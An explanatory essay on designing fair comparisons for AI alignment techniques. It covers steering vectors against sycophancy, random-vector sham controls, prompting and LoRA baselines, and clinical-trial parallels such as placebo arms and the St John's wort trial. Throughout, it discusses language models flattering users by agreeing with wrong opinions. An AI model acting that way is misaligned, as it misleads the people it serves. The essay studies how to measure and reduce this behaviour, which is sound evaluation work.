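# Inert controls and strong simple baselines in testing AI alignment techniques

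## Two questions a comparison can answer

An alignment technique is a method for making an AI model behave as its developers intend, or for detecting when it does not. To test one, researchers run the model with the technique and again under some other condition, then compare the results. Each condition is called an "arm" of the experiment, as in clinical trials. The choice of the other arm determines what a good result means, and can make the same technique look excellent or pointless.

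Language models, the systems behind chatbots, tend to agree with whatever opinion a user has stated, right or wrong. This tendency, called sycophancy, is one example of a problem that alignment techniques try to fix. One proposed remedy is steering, which means changing a model's activations while it runs in order to change its output. Activations are the numbers a model computes on its way from the input text to the next word. The model handles text in small pieces called tokens, and at each of its layers it holds a long list of numbers for every token. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) studied Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model with 28 layers and 1,536 numbers per token at each layer. Each list of 1,536 numbers is a point in a space of 1,536 dimensions, and a steering vector is a direction in which to push that point.

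Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, gave what has become the standard recipe. Write a question with two possible answers, one flattering and one honest. Feed the model the question with the flattering answer's letter attached, and record the activations at one layer. Do the same with the honest answer's letter, and subtract. Averaging over many questions washes out most of what is peculiar to any one of them:

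$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[a(q_i, s_i) - a(q_i, h_i)\big]$$

Here $a$ stands for the recorded activations, $q_i$ for a question, $s_i$ for its flattering answer and $h_i$ for its honest one. The vector $v$ points towards flattery. Researchers steer the model by replacing the activations $x$ at that layer with $x + \alpha v$ as it writes its reply. The steering factor is $\alpha$, and a negative value pushes the model away from flattery.

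Suppose the steered model flatters less than the untouched one. Steering is then better than doing nothing, but the vector's direction may have contributed little to the improvement. Adding a large vector to a network's activations disturbs the computation, which can improve the score by accident. If a model picks the flattering option 80 times in 100 on a test with two options per question, a vector that merely randomizes its answers will lower that to about 50, and the test will record a large reduction in flattery.

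Whether a vector does better than a random vector of the same size is therefore a separate question. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) tested whether "any push of the same size" would do by running ten random directions at the same strength as their real vectors. If a real vector does better than the random ones, its direction matters.

A third claim is that a vector works better than asking the model not to flatter, and neither of the other two claims is evidence for or against it. Kelkar and colleagues tested whether ready-made vectors for general roles, such as Skeptic or Judge, could replace a vector built specifically to reduce sycophancy. They did not include a condition with a simple instruction, such as "tell me if I'm wrong", which anyone can type above a question. Their experiment therefore cannot show whether any of these vectors is worth using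 when a one-sentence instruction might work as well.

Suppose that, out of 100 test questions, the untouched model flatters on 60, the model with a random vector on 55, the steered model on 40, and the model with a written instruction on 30. Steering then removes 20 flattering answers, 15 of them because of the vector's direction, while the written instruction removes 30.

### What the techniques do and what they cost

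Whether a technique is worth using depends on its price as well as its score, and the prices here differ enormously.

Prompting means making the request in words, usually in a system prompt, the block of instructions a model reads before the user's message. A variant called few-shot prompting puts worked examples before the question instead. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used examples of a model resisting pressure from a user. Prompting requires no training data beyond such examples and no access to the model's internals, and it adds only a few tokens to each conversation. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) remark in *Steering LLMs?* that a prompt can seem an unfair rival, since developers trained these models specifically to follow instructions. That training is part of why prompting requires so little,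 but it is already done by the time someone is deciding what to deploy.

Steering needs contrasting examples. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), an early account of the method, describes making a vector from a single pair of opposed prompts, such as one about love and one about hate. More pairs give a less noisy vector. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work for the claim that 50 to 200 are enough, while Kelkar and colleagues used about 2,000 for their sycophancy vector. Making a vector takes little computing because the model only has to process the examples, and its weights, the numbers it acquired in training, stay fixed. Panickssery and colleagues report that one vector takes under five minutes to make on a single graphics processor (GPU).

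Finding a good layer and steering factor takes additional work that is easy to leave out of the total. Steering too weakly has no effect and steering too strongly ruins the text, so Kelkar and colleagues tried eight nonzero strengths on each model, using questions set aside for tuning. Steering also requires direct access to the activations, which most customers of a commercial chatbot do not have.

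Finetuning changes the weights themselves, by training the model further on examples of the behaviour one wants. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is the light version. It freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. If $W$ is a square table of weights with $d$ rows and $d$ columns, LoRA replaces it with

$$W + BA$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and only $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $d$ columns. With $d = 4{,}096$ and $r = 8$, the correction contains 65,536 numbers, against nearly 16.8 million in $W$. Training still requires example answers, and it requires backward passes, the calculations that work out how each trainable number should change. Those take more time and memory than simply running the model. The sums need not be large, however. When Panickssery and colleagues finetuned a model of seven billion weights in the ordinary way, without LoRA, 1,000 examples took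 ten minutes on two GPUs. Getting good examples may well be the harder part.

A linear probe detects a property without changing the model's behaviour. It is a simple classifier that computes a score $w \cdot x + b$ from the activations $x$, where a high score means that the property is probably present. Fitting $w$ and $b$ is usually quick once the activations are on disk. Labelling takes more effort, since someone has to mark each example as flattering or not. Aamir and Bin Adil used a second language model to judge whether the small models had given up a correct answer under pressure.

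Probes can also fit meaningless labels. In a pilot, Aamir and Bin Adil had 52 labelled episodes and 1,536 numbers for each. With so many numbers per example, a linear rule can separate almost any labelling of its training data, so a probe has to be tested on examples it was not fitted to.

A probe's direction $w$ lies in the same space as a steering vector, so it can also be used for steering. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) trained probes to detect sycophancy and then added the probes' directions back into the model to steer it.

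A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for directions without any labels. It is a network that rewrites a model's activations as a few active features out of many, then tries to rebuild the original activations from those features. Training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_0$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt activation, $z$ is the list of feature strengths, and $\lVert z \rVert_0$ counts how many of them are not zero. The first term rewards accuracy, and the second rewards getting by with few features. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance. Jørgensen and Hansen describe the outcome as "a set of linear probes without known labels". Somebody still has to work out which feature, if any, corresponds to flattery.

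The feature can then serve as a detector or be used for steering. Jørgensen and Hansen steer by fixing one feature at a chosen strength, rebuilding the activations, and adding back whatever the SAE had failed to reproduce. That last step keeps the SAE's errors from altering the model's output.

SAEs reduce the need for labels but take a lot of data, computing and storage to train. For Gemma Scope, a public collection for the Gemma 2 models, Synced (2024), a technology news site, reported that Google DeepMind trained more than 400 SAEs on 4 to 16 billion tokens each. Google DeepMind (2024) said this took about 15% of the computing used to train the nine-billion-weight Gemma 2 model, and that it saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) say in *Gemma Scope* that such demands had limited research outside industry, which was a reason to release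 the collection openly. Google DeepMind (2025) has since released a similar collection for the whole Gemma 3 family. Downloading a finished SAE takes very few resources, but researchers working on a model that nobody has covered must train their own.

### Inert controls

An inert control is a comparison arm that either copies a technique's procedure without its supposed active ingredient or leaves the model untouched. These two kinds of control measure different things.

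Comparing the treated model with an untouched one measures the total effect of the intervention, whatever the cause. A sham intervention repeats the procedure without the ingredient being tested. For steering, the usual sham is a random vector scaled to the same length as the steering vector and applied at the same layer and tokens. Only the direction differs, so a consistent gap between the two vectors' effects is evidence that the direction matters. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) subtracts the effect of such random vectors from the effect of the real one for each test item.

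With $Y$ for the number of flattering answers, the total splits in two:

$$Y_{\text{untouched}} - Y_{\text{steered}} = \big(Y_{\text{untouched}} - Y_{\text{random}}\big) + \big(Y_{\text{random}} - Y_{\text{steered}}\big)$$

The first bracket is the effect of pushing the model at all, and the second is the effect of pushing it in this particular direction. In the invented example, 20 = 5 + 15. If the random vector had brought flattery down to 42, the sum would have been 20 = 18 + 2. The improvement over the untouched model would have been the same, but almost none of it would have come from the idea behind the vector. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), a study of where sycophancy comes from, reports scores for both the unsteered model and random directions so that readers can do this subtraction themselves.

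A comparison can also check whether the software that edits activations might be changing the output on its own, through rounding or a bug. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) includes a run with the steering factor set to zero for this reason. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) uses that control and also swaps activations for identical copies of themselves, which should change nothing.

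A good sham depends on what the ingredient is supposed to be. A probe is supposed to pick up a link between activations and labels, so Aamir and Bin Adil shuffled the labels and reran the whole procedure. For an instruction against flattery, a sham might be an equally long instruction about something else.

Medical researchers have names for all of these arms. *Glossary Terms* (2023), from the US trial registry ClinicalTrials.gov, lists a "no intervention arm" separately from a "sham comparator arm", in which participants undergo something that looks like the real procedure but has no active parts.

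### Rivals that work

The same glossary defines an active comparator as the arm of a clinical trial that receives a treatment health care providers consider effective.

The counterpart in AI research is the strong simple baseline, an inexpensive method that is known to work on the task and has been carefully tuned. An active comparator in medicine can cost as much as the new drug, but this baseline must be inexpensive because a complicated technique is only justified if it does better than a simple one. Tuning matters because beating a careless prompt that barely affects the model proves little, since such a prompt is closer to an inert control than to a competing method.

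A method can be the baseline in one experiment and the technique under test in another. Kelkar and colleagues used a steering vector built from 2,000 pairs as the established method that their ready-made vectors had to match, much like an active comparator. A linear probe is a natural baseline for an SAE, but a new probe must itself be compared with one trained on shuffled labels. The benchmark *AxBench* (2025) compares steering and SAEs with prompting and LoRA.

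An inert control tests whether a particular ingredient of a technique has an effect, while a strong simple baseline tests whether the technique is useful. Similarly, the ClinicalTrials.gov *protocol definitions* classify trials by purpose, separating "treatment" trials from "basic science" trials, which examine "the basic mechanism of action".

### Winning one comparison and losing the other

A method can beat every inert control and still be useless in practice because a simpler method works better. In the invented example, the steering vector reduces flattery to 40, compared with 55 for random vectors. That is a real effect, but a written sentence reduces flattery to 30, so nobody who only wanted a less flattering chatbot would build the vector. Running more test questions would make the gap between 40 and 55 more certain, but it wouldn't make the vector work better than the sentence.

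The instruction works better, but there is still a gap between 40 and 55. Pushing the activations in that direction changes how often the model flatters, and pushing them equally hard in random directions mostly does not, so the researchers have found something inside the network that affects the behaviour. It would take more work to show that the direction is how the model ordinarily represents flattery, but they have a place to start. The instruction by itself would not tell them where in the network the change happens.

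Suppose instead that the steered model flattered on 25 questions, the instructed model on 30 and the randomly pushed model on 26. Steering would beat the instruction on this test, but the explanation for why it works would be wrong, because a random vector would do nearly as well without any contrast pairs.

Usefulness also depends on more than the flattery score. A model could stop flattering by disagreeing with everything, including true statements, a danger that Chen and colleagues call over-correction. Kelkar and colleagues checked for it with eight true and eight false factual claims. A fair comparison would run the same check on a model given the written instruction, since a model told to be critical might also disagree too much.

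Comparing two methods head-to-head also doesn't show whether they work better together. A steering vector that reduces flattery less than a sentence in the prompt does might still reduce it further when combined with that sentence. Testing this requires an arm that uses both. Panickssery and colleagues included one, adding and subtracting their vectors under system prompts that asked for the behaviour or for its opposite.

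## Why clinical trials use both placebos and working treatments

Drug researchers have argued for decades over which groups a trial needs. Their standard reference is the guideline E10, *Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2000). The International Conference on Harmonisation (ICH) wrote it as one of its common guidelines for testing medicines in the European Union, Japan and the United States. Agreement on E10 took more than six years, according to *Choice of Control in Clinical Trials* (Huitfeldt, Danielson and colleagues, 2001), a critique from a European federation of drug-industry statisticians. Japan had traditionally been reluctant to use placebos, while the United States favoured them most.

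E10 likewise separates testing whether a treatment works from testing how it compares with another.

### Five kinds of control

In a placebo-controlled trial, researchers randomly assign patients to the new drug or to a dummy that looks the same but does not contain it. Usually the trial is double-blind, so neither patients nor staff know who is taking which. A placebo controls for the effect of patients believing they are being treated, but ICH says this is not its only or major benefit. Patients also recover on their own, take other medicines, and tend to enrol when they feel worst and then drift back towards their usual state (regression to the mean). Hopeful doctors may see progress where there is none. All of this happens in both arms, so the difference between the arms measures what the drug itself does.

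A no-treatment control works like a placebo control, except that everyone knows who is being treated. ICH recommends it mainly where blinding is impractical and the outcome can be measured objectively. It can also measure the effect of the whole treatment, including the parts that a placebo shares. For example, the base of a skin cream may soothe or irritate the skin even without the drug. Comparing the full cream with the base alone isolates the drug's effect, while comparing it with no treatment measures the effect of the drug and base together. Similarly, comparing a steered model with one steered by a random vector isolates the effect of the chosen direction, while comparing it with an unmodified model measures the whole effect of steering.

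Dose-comparison trials give different groups different amounts of the drug. If patients do better as the dose rises, the drug has an effect, even when no two doses clearly differ. If every dose does equally well and the trial has no placebo group, researchers can't tell whether all the doses worked or none did.

An active-control trial compares the new drug with an active comparator, a drug already known to work. The researchers may be trying to show that the new drug works better (superiority) or only that it works about as well.

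External controls are patients from outside the trial, often treated years earlier. ICH trusts these controls least, because the patients may differ from the new ones in ways that nobody recorded, and trials that rely on them tend to overestimate the benefit. External controls are good enough when the effect is dramatic and very unlikely to have happened without treatment, as with general anaesthesia.

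ICH sums up what the main designs can show in a chart, given here in part:

| Design | Size of the drug's own effect | Whether there is any effect | Effect of dose | How two drugs compare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Dose comparison | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Active control, new drug superior | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Active control, new drug about as good | No | Possibly | No | Possibly |
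| Placebo and active control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

### When two drugs do equally well

The word "possibly" is in that chart because a tie is hard to interpret. Suppose 100 patients take a new drug, 100 take the standard one, and 50 recover in each group. If only 30 in 100 would have recovered without treatment, the new drug works as well as the old one. But the results would look the same if neither drug did anything in this trial and 50 in 100 would have recovered anyway, perhaps because the researchers enrolled people who were already getting better.

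A tie between two arms of a trial is informative only if the trial has assay sensitivity, which ICH defines as the ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. A clear difference between the arms demonstrates this ability, but a tie does not. A placebo-controlled trial that finds no benefit doesn't demonstrate it either, because either the drug doesn't work or the trial could not have detected its effect.

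A three-arm trial, with a placebo, the standard drug and the new drug, removes most of the ambiguity of a two-arm trial. If 30 patients recover on the placebo and 50 on each drug, both drugs work. If 50 recover on the placebo too, the trial has failed to detect the benefit of a drug that worked in other trials, so it is weak evidence against the new one. If 30 recover on the placebo, 30 on the new drug and 50 on the standard drug, the new drug showed no benefit in a trial that could detect one of that size.

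When researchers can't include a placebo arm, they can run a non-inferiority trial to try to show that the new treatment, if worse than the standard one, is worse by less than a margin fixed in advance. The trial succeeds if its confidence interval, the range of differences reasonably compatible with the data, excludes a shortfall as large as the margin.

The margin must be no larger than the smallest benefit over placebo that the standard drug reliably delivers, because a new drug that falls short by that much might have no effect. Researchers usually choose a smaller margin, so that a successful new drug also keeps a fair share of the standard drug's benefit.

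This design still depends on placebo groups from older trials. The researchers have to show that those trials regularly found the standard drug better than placebo, and then copy them closely, with similar patients, doses and measurements. ICH accepts this for many infections, where far more patients recover with treatment than without it. ICH is much more doubtful about depression, anxiety, dementia, angina and seasonal allergies. Drugs for these conditions work, but well-run trials often fail to show it, so nobody can say what minimum benefit to expect in the next trial.

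Careless work is also more dangerous in a non-inferiority trial. If patients skip their pills, or doctors enrol people who don't have the disease, the results in the two arms become more similar. This makes it harder for a sponsor to show superiority but can make it easier to show non-inferiority. Huitfeldt and colleagues reply that sponsors still have a reason to be careful, because noisy measurements widen the confidence interval and make success harder. They concede that carelessness may also shrink the apparent difference. Their stronger complaint is that E10 gives no method for calculating the margin, as the guideline itself states. They add that diagnosis and measurement improve over time, so a trial that closely copies an old one may use outdated methods.

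### St John's wort, sertraline and placebo

Ties are hard to interpret in depression trials. *Effect of Hypericum perforatum (St John's Wort) in Major Depressive Disorder* (Hypericum Depression Trial Study Group, 2002) reports a trial that compared St John's wort extract with a placebo. A third group took sertraline, an established antidepressant, to check that the trial could detect a drug that works.

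The researchers recruited adults with major depression at 12 clinics in the United States between December 1998 and June 2000. They first gave 428 people a placebo for a week. Some dropped out or no longer qualified, and the researchers randomly assigned the remaining 340 to the extract (113), placebo (116) or sertraline (111). The treatments looked identical, and doctors could raise the dose if a patient was not improving enough.

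After eight weeks the group compared two primary outcomes, the measures they had chosen in advance as decisive. The first was the change in score on the Hamilton Depression Scale, where a fall means improvement. Patients needed a score of at least 20 to enter the trial. The second was the share of patients with a full response, meaning a Hamilton score of 8 or less and a doctor's rating of "much improved" or "very much improved" on the Clinical Global Impressions improvement scale. That rating was also a secondary outcome.

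| Outcome at eight weeks | St John's wort | Placebo | Sertraline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 113 | 116 | 109 |
| Average change in Hamilton score | −8.68 | −9.20 | −10.53 |
| Full response | 23.9% | 31.9% | 24.8% |
| Partial response | 14.2% | 11.2% | 23.9% |
| Doctor's improvement rating (lower is better) | 2.50 | 2.45 | 2.04 |

Neither treatment clearly beat placebo on the primary outcomes. The extract did slightly worse than placebo on both, but chance could easily explain the differences (P = 0.59 for the Hamilton score and 0.21 for full response). Sertraline did somewhat better than placebo on the Hamilton score (P = 0.18) and somewhat worse on full response (P = 0.26), but neither difference was statistically significant. Sertraline did beat placebo on the doctors' rating (P = 0.02), while the extract showed no benefit on any measure.

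Without a placebo group, the researchers would have seen full response rates of 23.9% for the herb and 24.8% for sertraline, a standard antidepressant, and the herb could easily have seemed just as effective. The study group notes that some earlier trials had reached similar conclusions. If the researchers had left out sertraline instead, the result would have looked like straightforward evidence that the herb doesn't work. Because they had all three groups, they had to consider that the trial might have been unable to detect a working antidepressant.

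The trial gave no support for using the extract in moderately severe depression, but it did not prove the extract useless. Sertraline's failure to beat placebo was not unusual, since the study group cites research in which established antidepressants failed to do so in up to 35% of trials. The trial was large enough to detect moderate effects, of at least 0.40 standard deviations, but sertraline's effect on the Hamilton score was only 0.24. Dosing may have contributed, since the protocol capped sertraline at half its highest recommended dose.

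A rough calculation from the published standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval for the extract that runs from about 1.3 Hamilton points better than placebo to about 2.4 points worse. Sertraline's estimated advantage over placebo was 1.3 points. The trial therefore makes a large benefit from the extract unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a small one, perhaps as large as sertraline's, which is only just within the interval.

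Sertraline's success on the doctors' rating is some evidence of assay sensitivity, but this was one of several secondary outcomes, and the blinding was imperfect. Doctors correctly guessed the treatment for 66% of patients on sertraline, 29% of those on the extract and 36% of those on placebo. Knowing who was on sertraline could have led them to rate those patients more generously. However, sertraline patients who correctly guessed their own treatment improved no more on the Hamilton scale than those who didn't.

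Other trials of the same herb used different arms. *Effectiveness of St John's wort in major depression* (2001) compared an extract with placebo alone in 200 outpatients. Without a standard drug for comparison, a finding of no benefit could mean either that the extract didn't work or that the trial couldn't detect a benefit. A German non-inferiority trial, summarised in *St John's Wort and Major Depression*, compared an extract with the antidepressant paroxetine in 251 outpatients, and the summary lists no placebo arm. A tie in that trial would suggest that the extract works only if other evidence showed that paroxetine works in trials of that kind. *A Double-blind, randomized trial of St John's wort, fluoxetine, and placebo* (2005) again used three arms.

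### The dispute over placebos

The obvious drawback of a three-arm trial is that some patients get a placebo instead of an existing treatment. The St John's wort trial assigned 116 people with major depression to a placebo for eight weeks, although antidepressants existed.

Rothman and Michels (1994), in *The Continuing Unethical Use of Placebo Controls*, argued that giving placebos to trial patients is wrong whenever an effective treatment exists, even if the patients know they may get a placebo and consent. In their view, consent doesn't release a doctor from their duty to the patient.

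Rothman (1996) also criticized the science of placebo trials in *Placebo mania*, calling it "only common sense to ask whether the new treatment beats the old". He credited the statistician Austin Bradford Hill with the point that nobody cares whether a new treatment is better than nothing. Rothman wrote that placebos made sense when there was usually no effective treatment to compare with, but that placebo trials should become less common as medicine advances.

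Robert Temple and Susan Ellenberg, of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), replied in 2000 that a placebo is acceptable if going without treatment for the length of the trial will not harm the patient. Few people would object to a placebo in a short hay fever trial, but nobody should accept one where delaying treatment could kill. Temple and Ellenberg also denied that comparing a new drug with an old one is enough, because similar results often give no reliable evidence that the new drug works. Temple, quoted in *The debate over placebo controls continues*, said of non-inferiority trials that "there are a lot of circumstances in which it is simply not interpretable".

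*Placebo Ethics*, a 2001 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, criticises both the defenders and the opponents of placebos. It faults the defenders for never stating precisely when a placebo is ethical. Words like "harm" and "discomfort" leave much to interpretation, since eight weeks of untreated depression could count as either.

*What makes placebo-controlled trials unethical?* (2002) also defends placebos, arguing that a clinical trial is a different activity from medical care, so the duty to give each patient the best available treatment does not transfer directly to trials. In *Questioning the methodologic superiority of 'placebo' over 'active' controlled trials* (2009), Howick examines and rejects the scientific reasons for thinking active-control trials inferior. Writing for Oxford's Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine (CEBM), he asks whether a doctor can ethically recommend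 a placebo trial to a depressed patient when established therapies exist.

The World Medical Association has relaxed its position on placebos since 2000. Its *Declaration of Helsinki* sets out ethical principles for medical research, and the 2000 revision advocated placebo-controlled trials only where no proven treatment exists, according to the association's *Background information on the Declaration of Helsinki*. The *Declaration of Helsinki* (2024) requires researchers to test a new treatment against the best proven ones, with two exceptions. They may use a placebo or no treatment if no proven treatment exists, or if they need to for "compelling and scientifically sound methodological reasons", provided that missing the best proven treatment doesn't expose patients to additional risk of serious or irreversible harm. The declaration warns against abusing the second exception.

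The general rule in the 2024 text is close to what Rothman and Michels wanted, and the second exception is close to Temple and Ellenberg's argument. A new three-arm trial in depression would have to rely on that exception. The methodological reason for including a placebo is strong, because established antidepressants often fail to beat it. The risk of harm is harder to judge. The St John's wort researchers excluded anyone who had attempted suicide in the past year or seemed at risk of it. This made the placebo safer to give, but the results applied to fewer patients.

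Much of the scientific disagreement comes from differences between diseases. Older trials can replace a placebo arm for an infection that antibiotics reliably cure, so withholding the antibiotic would gain little. Older trials of depression treatments are not a reliable substitute. The worst cases are those where a placebo is unethical and the older evidence is out of date. ICH gives the example of drugs that dissolve blood clots after a heart attack. Nobody could ethically withhold these drugs, but newer procedures for reopening arteries may have changed how much the drugs help, so there is no sound basis for setting a non-inferiority margin.

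Trials do not always follow this principle. *New Public Citizen Study Revealed Widespread Use of Placebo-Only Control Groups* (AbuDagga, 2018) reports that placebo-only controls were common in trials supporting FDA approval of drugs for nine life-threatening diseases. Public Citizen, an American consumer advocacy group, did the study.

### Adding the new drug to the old

An add-on design avoids much of this conflict. Every patient gets the proven standard treatment, and the researchers randomly add either the new drug or a placebo. A clear difference between the arms is still evidence that the new drug has an effect. D'Aquila and colleagues tested the HIV drug nevirapine this way in 1996, giving all patients two established drugs and adding either nevirapine or a matching placebo.

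The active-control trial can be the less ethical choice here, even though it has no placebo-only arm. If the researchers had compared nevirapine alone with the two established drugs, half the patients would have lost treatments known to help them. As ICH points out, patients who receive a new drug in an active-control trial also go without standard therapy, and the new drug may be ineffective or harmful.

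An add-on trial, however, tests only whether the new drug helps people who are already taking the old one. It provides little evidence of how well the new drug would work alone. The old treatment must also leave room for improvement. If it already cures 95 patients in 100, a new drug can add at most five cures, and Huitfeldt and colleagues warn that such a ceiling can make a drug look weaker than it is. According to ICH, add-on trials tend to succeed when the two drugs act through different mechanisms.

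An add-on trial also cannot show whether two treatments strengthen or weaken each other, because nobody takes the new drug alone. That requires a factorial design, with arms for neither treatment, each one alone, and both together. Researchers used one to show that aspirin and the clot-dissolving drug streptokinase each reduced deaths after a heart attack, and that their benefits were additive.

### Why doctors and payers want direct comparisons

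A doctor choosing between two drugs needs to know how they compare. ICH advises against relying on comparisons of results from separate placebo-controlled trials, since the trials may have enrolled different patients or measured them differently. A direct comparison tests both drugs in the same trial.

A payer, such as an insurer or a public health service, faces the same choice but must also consider price. Suppose that 30 patients in 100 recover on placebo, 50 on an old drug that costs $100 per patient, and 52 on a new drug that costs $1,000 per patient. Compared with placebo, the new drug produces 22 extra recoveries per 100 patients, at about $4,500 per extra recovery. Compared with the old drug, it produces two, at an additional $45,000 each. The placebo comparison is correct, but a payer who saw only that figure would underestimate roughly tenfold the cost of each extra recovery gained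 by switching from the old drug.

A new drug can be worth having even if it is no more effective than the old one. ICH notes that a less effective treatment may still be useful if it is safer, and a new drug that only equals the old one may suit patients who cannot tolerate the existing drug. The comparison still has to be fair, because outperforming an underdosed drug shows little about which drug is better.

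Direct comparisons also need more patients. Two working drugs usually differ from each other by less than either differs from placebo, and detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many patients. A drug company that only needs to show that its product works therefore has a practical reason to choose a placebo.

### What carries over to AI experiments

A tie between two alignment techniques is as ambiguous as a tie between two drugs. Suppose a steered model and a model with a written instruction each flatter the user on 30 of 100 test questions. If the untouched model flatters on 60, both methods work, but if it also flatters on 30, neither had any effect on this test. Testing the untouched model distinguishes these cases, as the placebo does in a three-arm trial.

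Researchers can also use a strong simple baseline to check the test itself, as the St John's wort trial used sertraline. If a new steering vector makes no difference, either the vector or the test may be at fault. The questions may rarely elicit flattery, or the scoring may miss it. Running an instruction that reliably reduced flattery on similar tests helps separate these possibilities. If the instruction works and the vector doesn't, the vector is probably at fault. If both fail, the researchers should inspect the test before giving up on the vector.

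In tests of alignment techniques, the ethical reason for leaving out a placebo arm mostly disappears. No patient goes without care when a researcher leaves a model untouched on a set of test questions, so the dispute between Rothman and Temple has no real counterpart in the laboratory. An additional arm takes only computing time and some effort. Researchers can therefore run the inert control alongside the two methods they are comparing, which removes the main reason for relying on old results to interpret a tie. The exception is an experiment on live users, where someone asking a chatbot about chest pain could be harmed if assigned to the arm with a safety measure switched off.

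Rerunning a model also allows a cleaner comparison than is possible in most clinical trials. A patient who has recovered from depression on one drug can't return to the same state of illness to try another. A model with fixed weights can answer the same question under every condition, starting from the same state each time. Researchers can then compare conditions question by question, so that differences in difficulty between questions cancel out, instead of relying on random assignment to make two groups alike.

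Regression to the mean can distort tests of AI models, as it can clinical trials. Many models generate text partly at random, so a question that drew flattery once may not do so again. If researchers rerun only the questions that drew flattery, it will probably fall even if they change nothing. They can detect this effect by rerunning an unchanged model on the same questions.

Copying a rival method's score from an earlier paper is like using an external control in a clinical trial. The earlier team may have used another version of the model, different questions or a more lenient judge. ICH tolerates external controls where a better design is impossible or unethical, which is rarely the case when anyone can download the model.

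Unlike a patient given a sugar pill, a model given a random vector doesn't need to be deceived, but whoever grades the answers can still be biased. Researchers should therefore not tell the judge, human or machine, which arm an answer came from. Even then, garbled sentences may reveal that a model was steered, much as side effects may have helped doctors identify the patients on sertraline.

The analogy with clinical trials is most likely to mislead about sample size. The St John's wort trial enrolled 340 people, so its results are evidence about how depressed patients in general respond. An experiment that puts 340 questions to one model has a sample of only one model. Adding more questions will make the result for that model more precise, but it won't show whether the technique works on another model.

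## Building an inert control and checking that it does nothing

Before building an inert control, researchers have to decide which part of the alignment technique is supposed to cause the effect, whereas a pharmacist making a placebo already knows which substance to leave out. The claim "steering reduces flattery" doesn't specify that part, because the effect could come from the steering vector's direction, its size or the software that adds it. A more specific claim would be that flattery falls because the vector points from flattering answers towards honest ones. The researchers can then build a control that copies the whole procedure and changes only the vector's direction.

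Copying the whole procedure means using the same layer, tokens, questions, text-generation settings, and judge, and tuning the control in the same way. If chance alone moves a score by about 5 points between runs, the best of eight useless settings will look about 7 points better than the average one. If the real vector is tested at eight settings and the control at only one, part of the gap between them comes from selecting the vector's best score. Choosing the strength on separate questions, as Kelkar and colleagues did, removes most of this advantage.

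The untouched model stays in the experiment as its own arm. Without it, nobody can tell whether the control did anything.

### Random vectors of the same length

To make a matched random vector, draw one random number from a bell curve for each dimension and rescale the result to the length of the steering vector $v$:

$$r = \lVert v \rVert \, \frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert}, \qquad g \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

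In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector is almost certain to be nearly at right angles to the intended direction $v$, so it contains almost none of $v$. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for a right angle. With 4,096 dimensions, the cosine is typically about 1/64 in size.

In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict whether the next event in a story would change the relations between characters, then used the probe's direction to steer a model as it wrote. Their control was a single random direction, made exactly perpendicular to the probe's. They compared four arms: no steering, the probe's direction added, the probe's direction subtracted, and the random direction added at the same strength. In each arm, the model wrote 100 stories at each strength, starting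 from the same random seeds.

The subtraction arm is a useful extra because a push that merely disturbed the model would probably change the stories in the same way whether the direction was added or subtracted. At the two highest strengths, one instead raised the share of social events and the other lowered it, as intended. However, the main significance tests compared each direction with no steering, which measures the total effect of the push. The random arm also used only one direction, and another random direction might have behaved differently.

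Two vectors of equal length can also differ greatly in how likely they are to affect the output. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* identified up to 16 directions to which a model's choice between answer letters was most sensitive. The part of the steering vector in those directions made up 15.4% of its squared length but produced 96.3% of its effect on the letters. A random vector in 4,096 dimensions has on average only 16/4,096, or about 0.4%, of its squared length in 16 such directions. A real vector could therefore outperform random ones just because more of it lies in sensitive directions, whatever it is supposed to mean.

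One remedy is to draw random vectors that resemble real activations. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ records this pattern. Drawing $g$ from $\mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma)$ instead of $\mathcal{N}(0, I)$ gives random vectors that tend to point in the directions where activations vary most. The same study used ten of these in its test of the sensitive directions. They are a tougher control than ordinary random vectors, so comparing a real vector with both kinds is a stricter test.

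### Subtracting the effect of the random vectors

The main experiment in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* shows how to do the subtraction. The researchers used NormBank, a collection of behaviours that people have labelled as taboo, normal or expected in a given setting. They turned the behaviours into multiple-choice questions in which A meant taboo, B normal and C expected, and built vectors to push four models from one label towards another.

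For each question they computed a margin $m$, the log of the target answer's probability minus the log of the other answer's. The effect of a vector is the margin with steering minus the margin without it. They then subtracted the average effect of five random vectors of the same length:

$$\Delta_{\text{adjusted}} = \Delta m(v) - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5} \Delta m(r_k)$$

Suppose the untouched model has a margin of −1.0 on some question, and the steering vector raises it to 3.5, a change of 4.5. The five random vectors change the margin by 0.1, −0.2, 0.3, 0.0 and 0.3, an average of 0.1, so the adjusted effect is 4.4. Subtracting question by question gives the same overall average as subtracting at the end, but it also shows how many questions moved the right way and how much the effect varies.

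Raw margins are comparable only when the answers have the same format, since a letter and a whole phrase have different ranges of probability. So the researchers compared raw effects only within a format, and ran standardized versions as a further check. Standardizing usually means dividing an effect by a measure of spread so it no longer depends on the original units.

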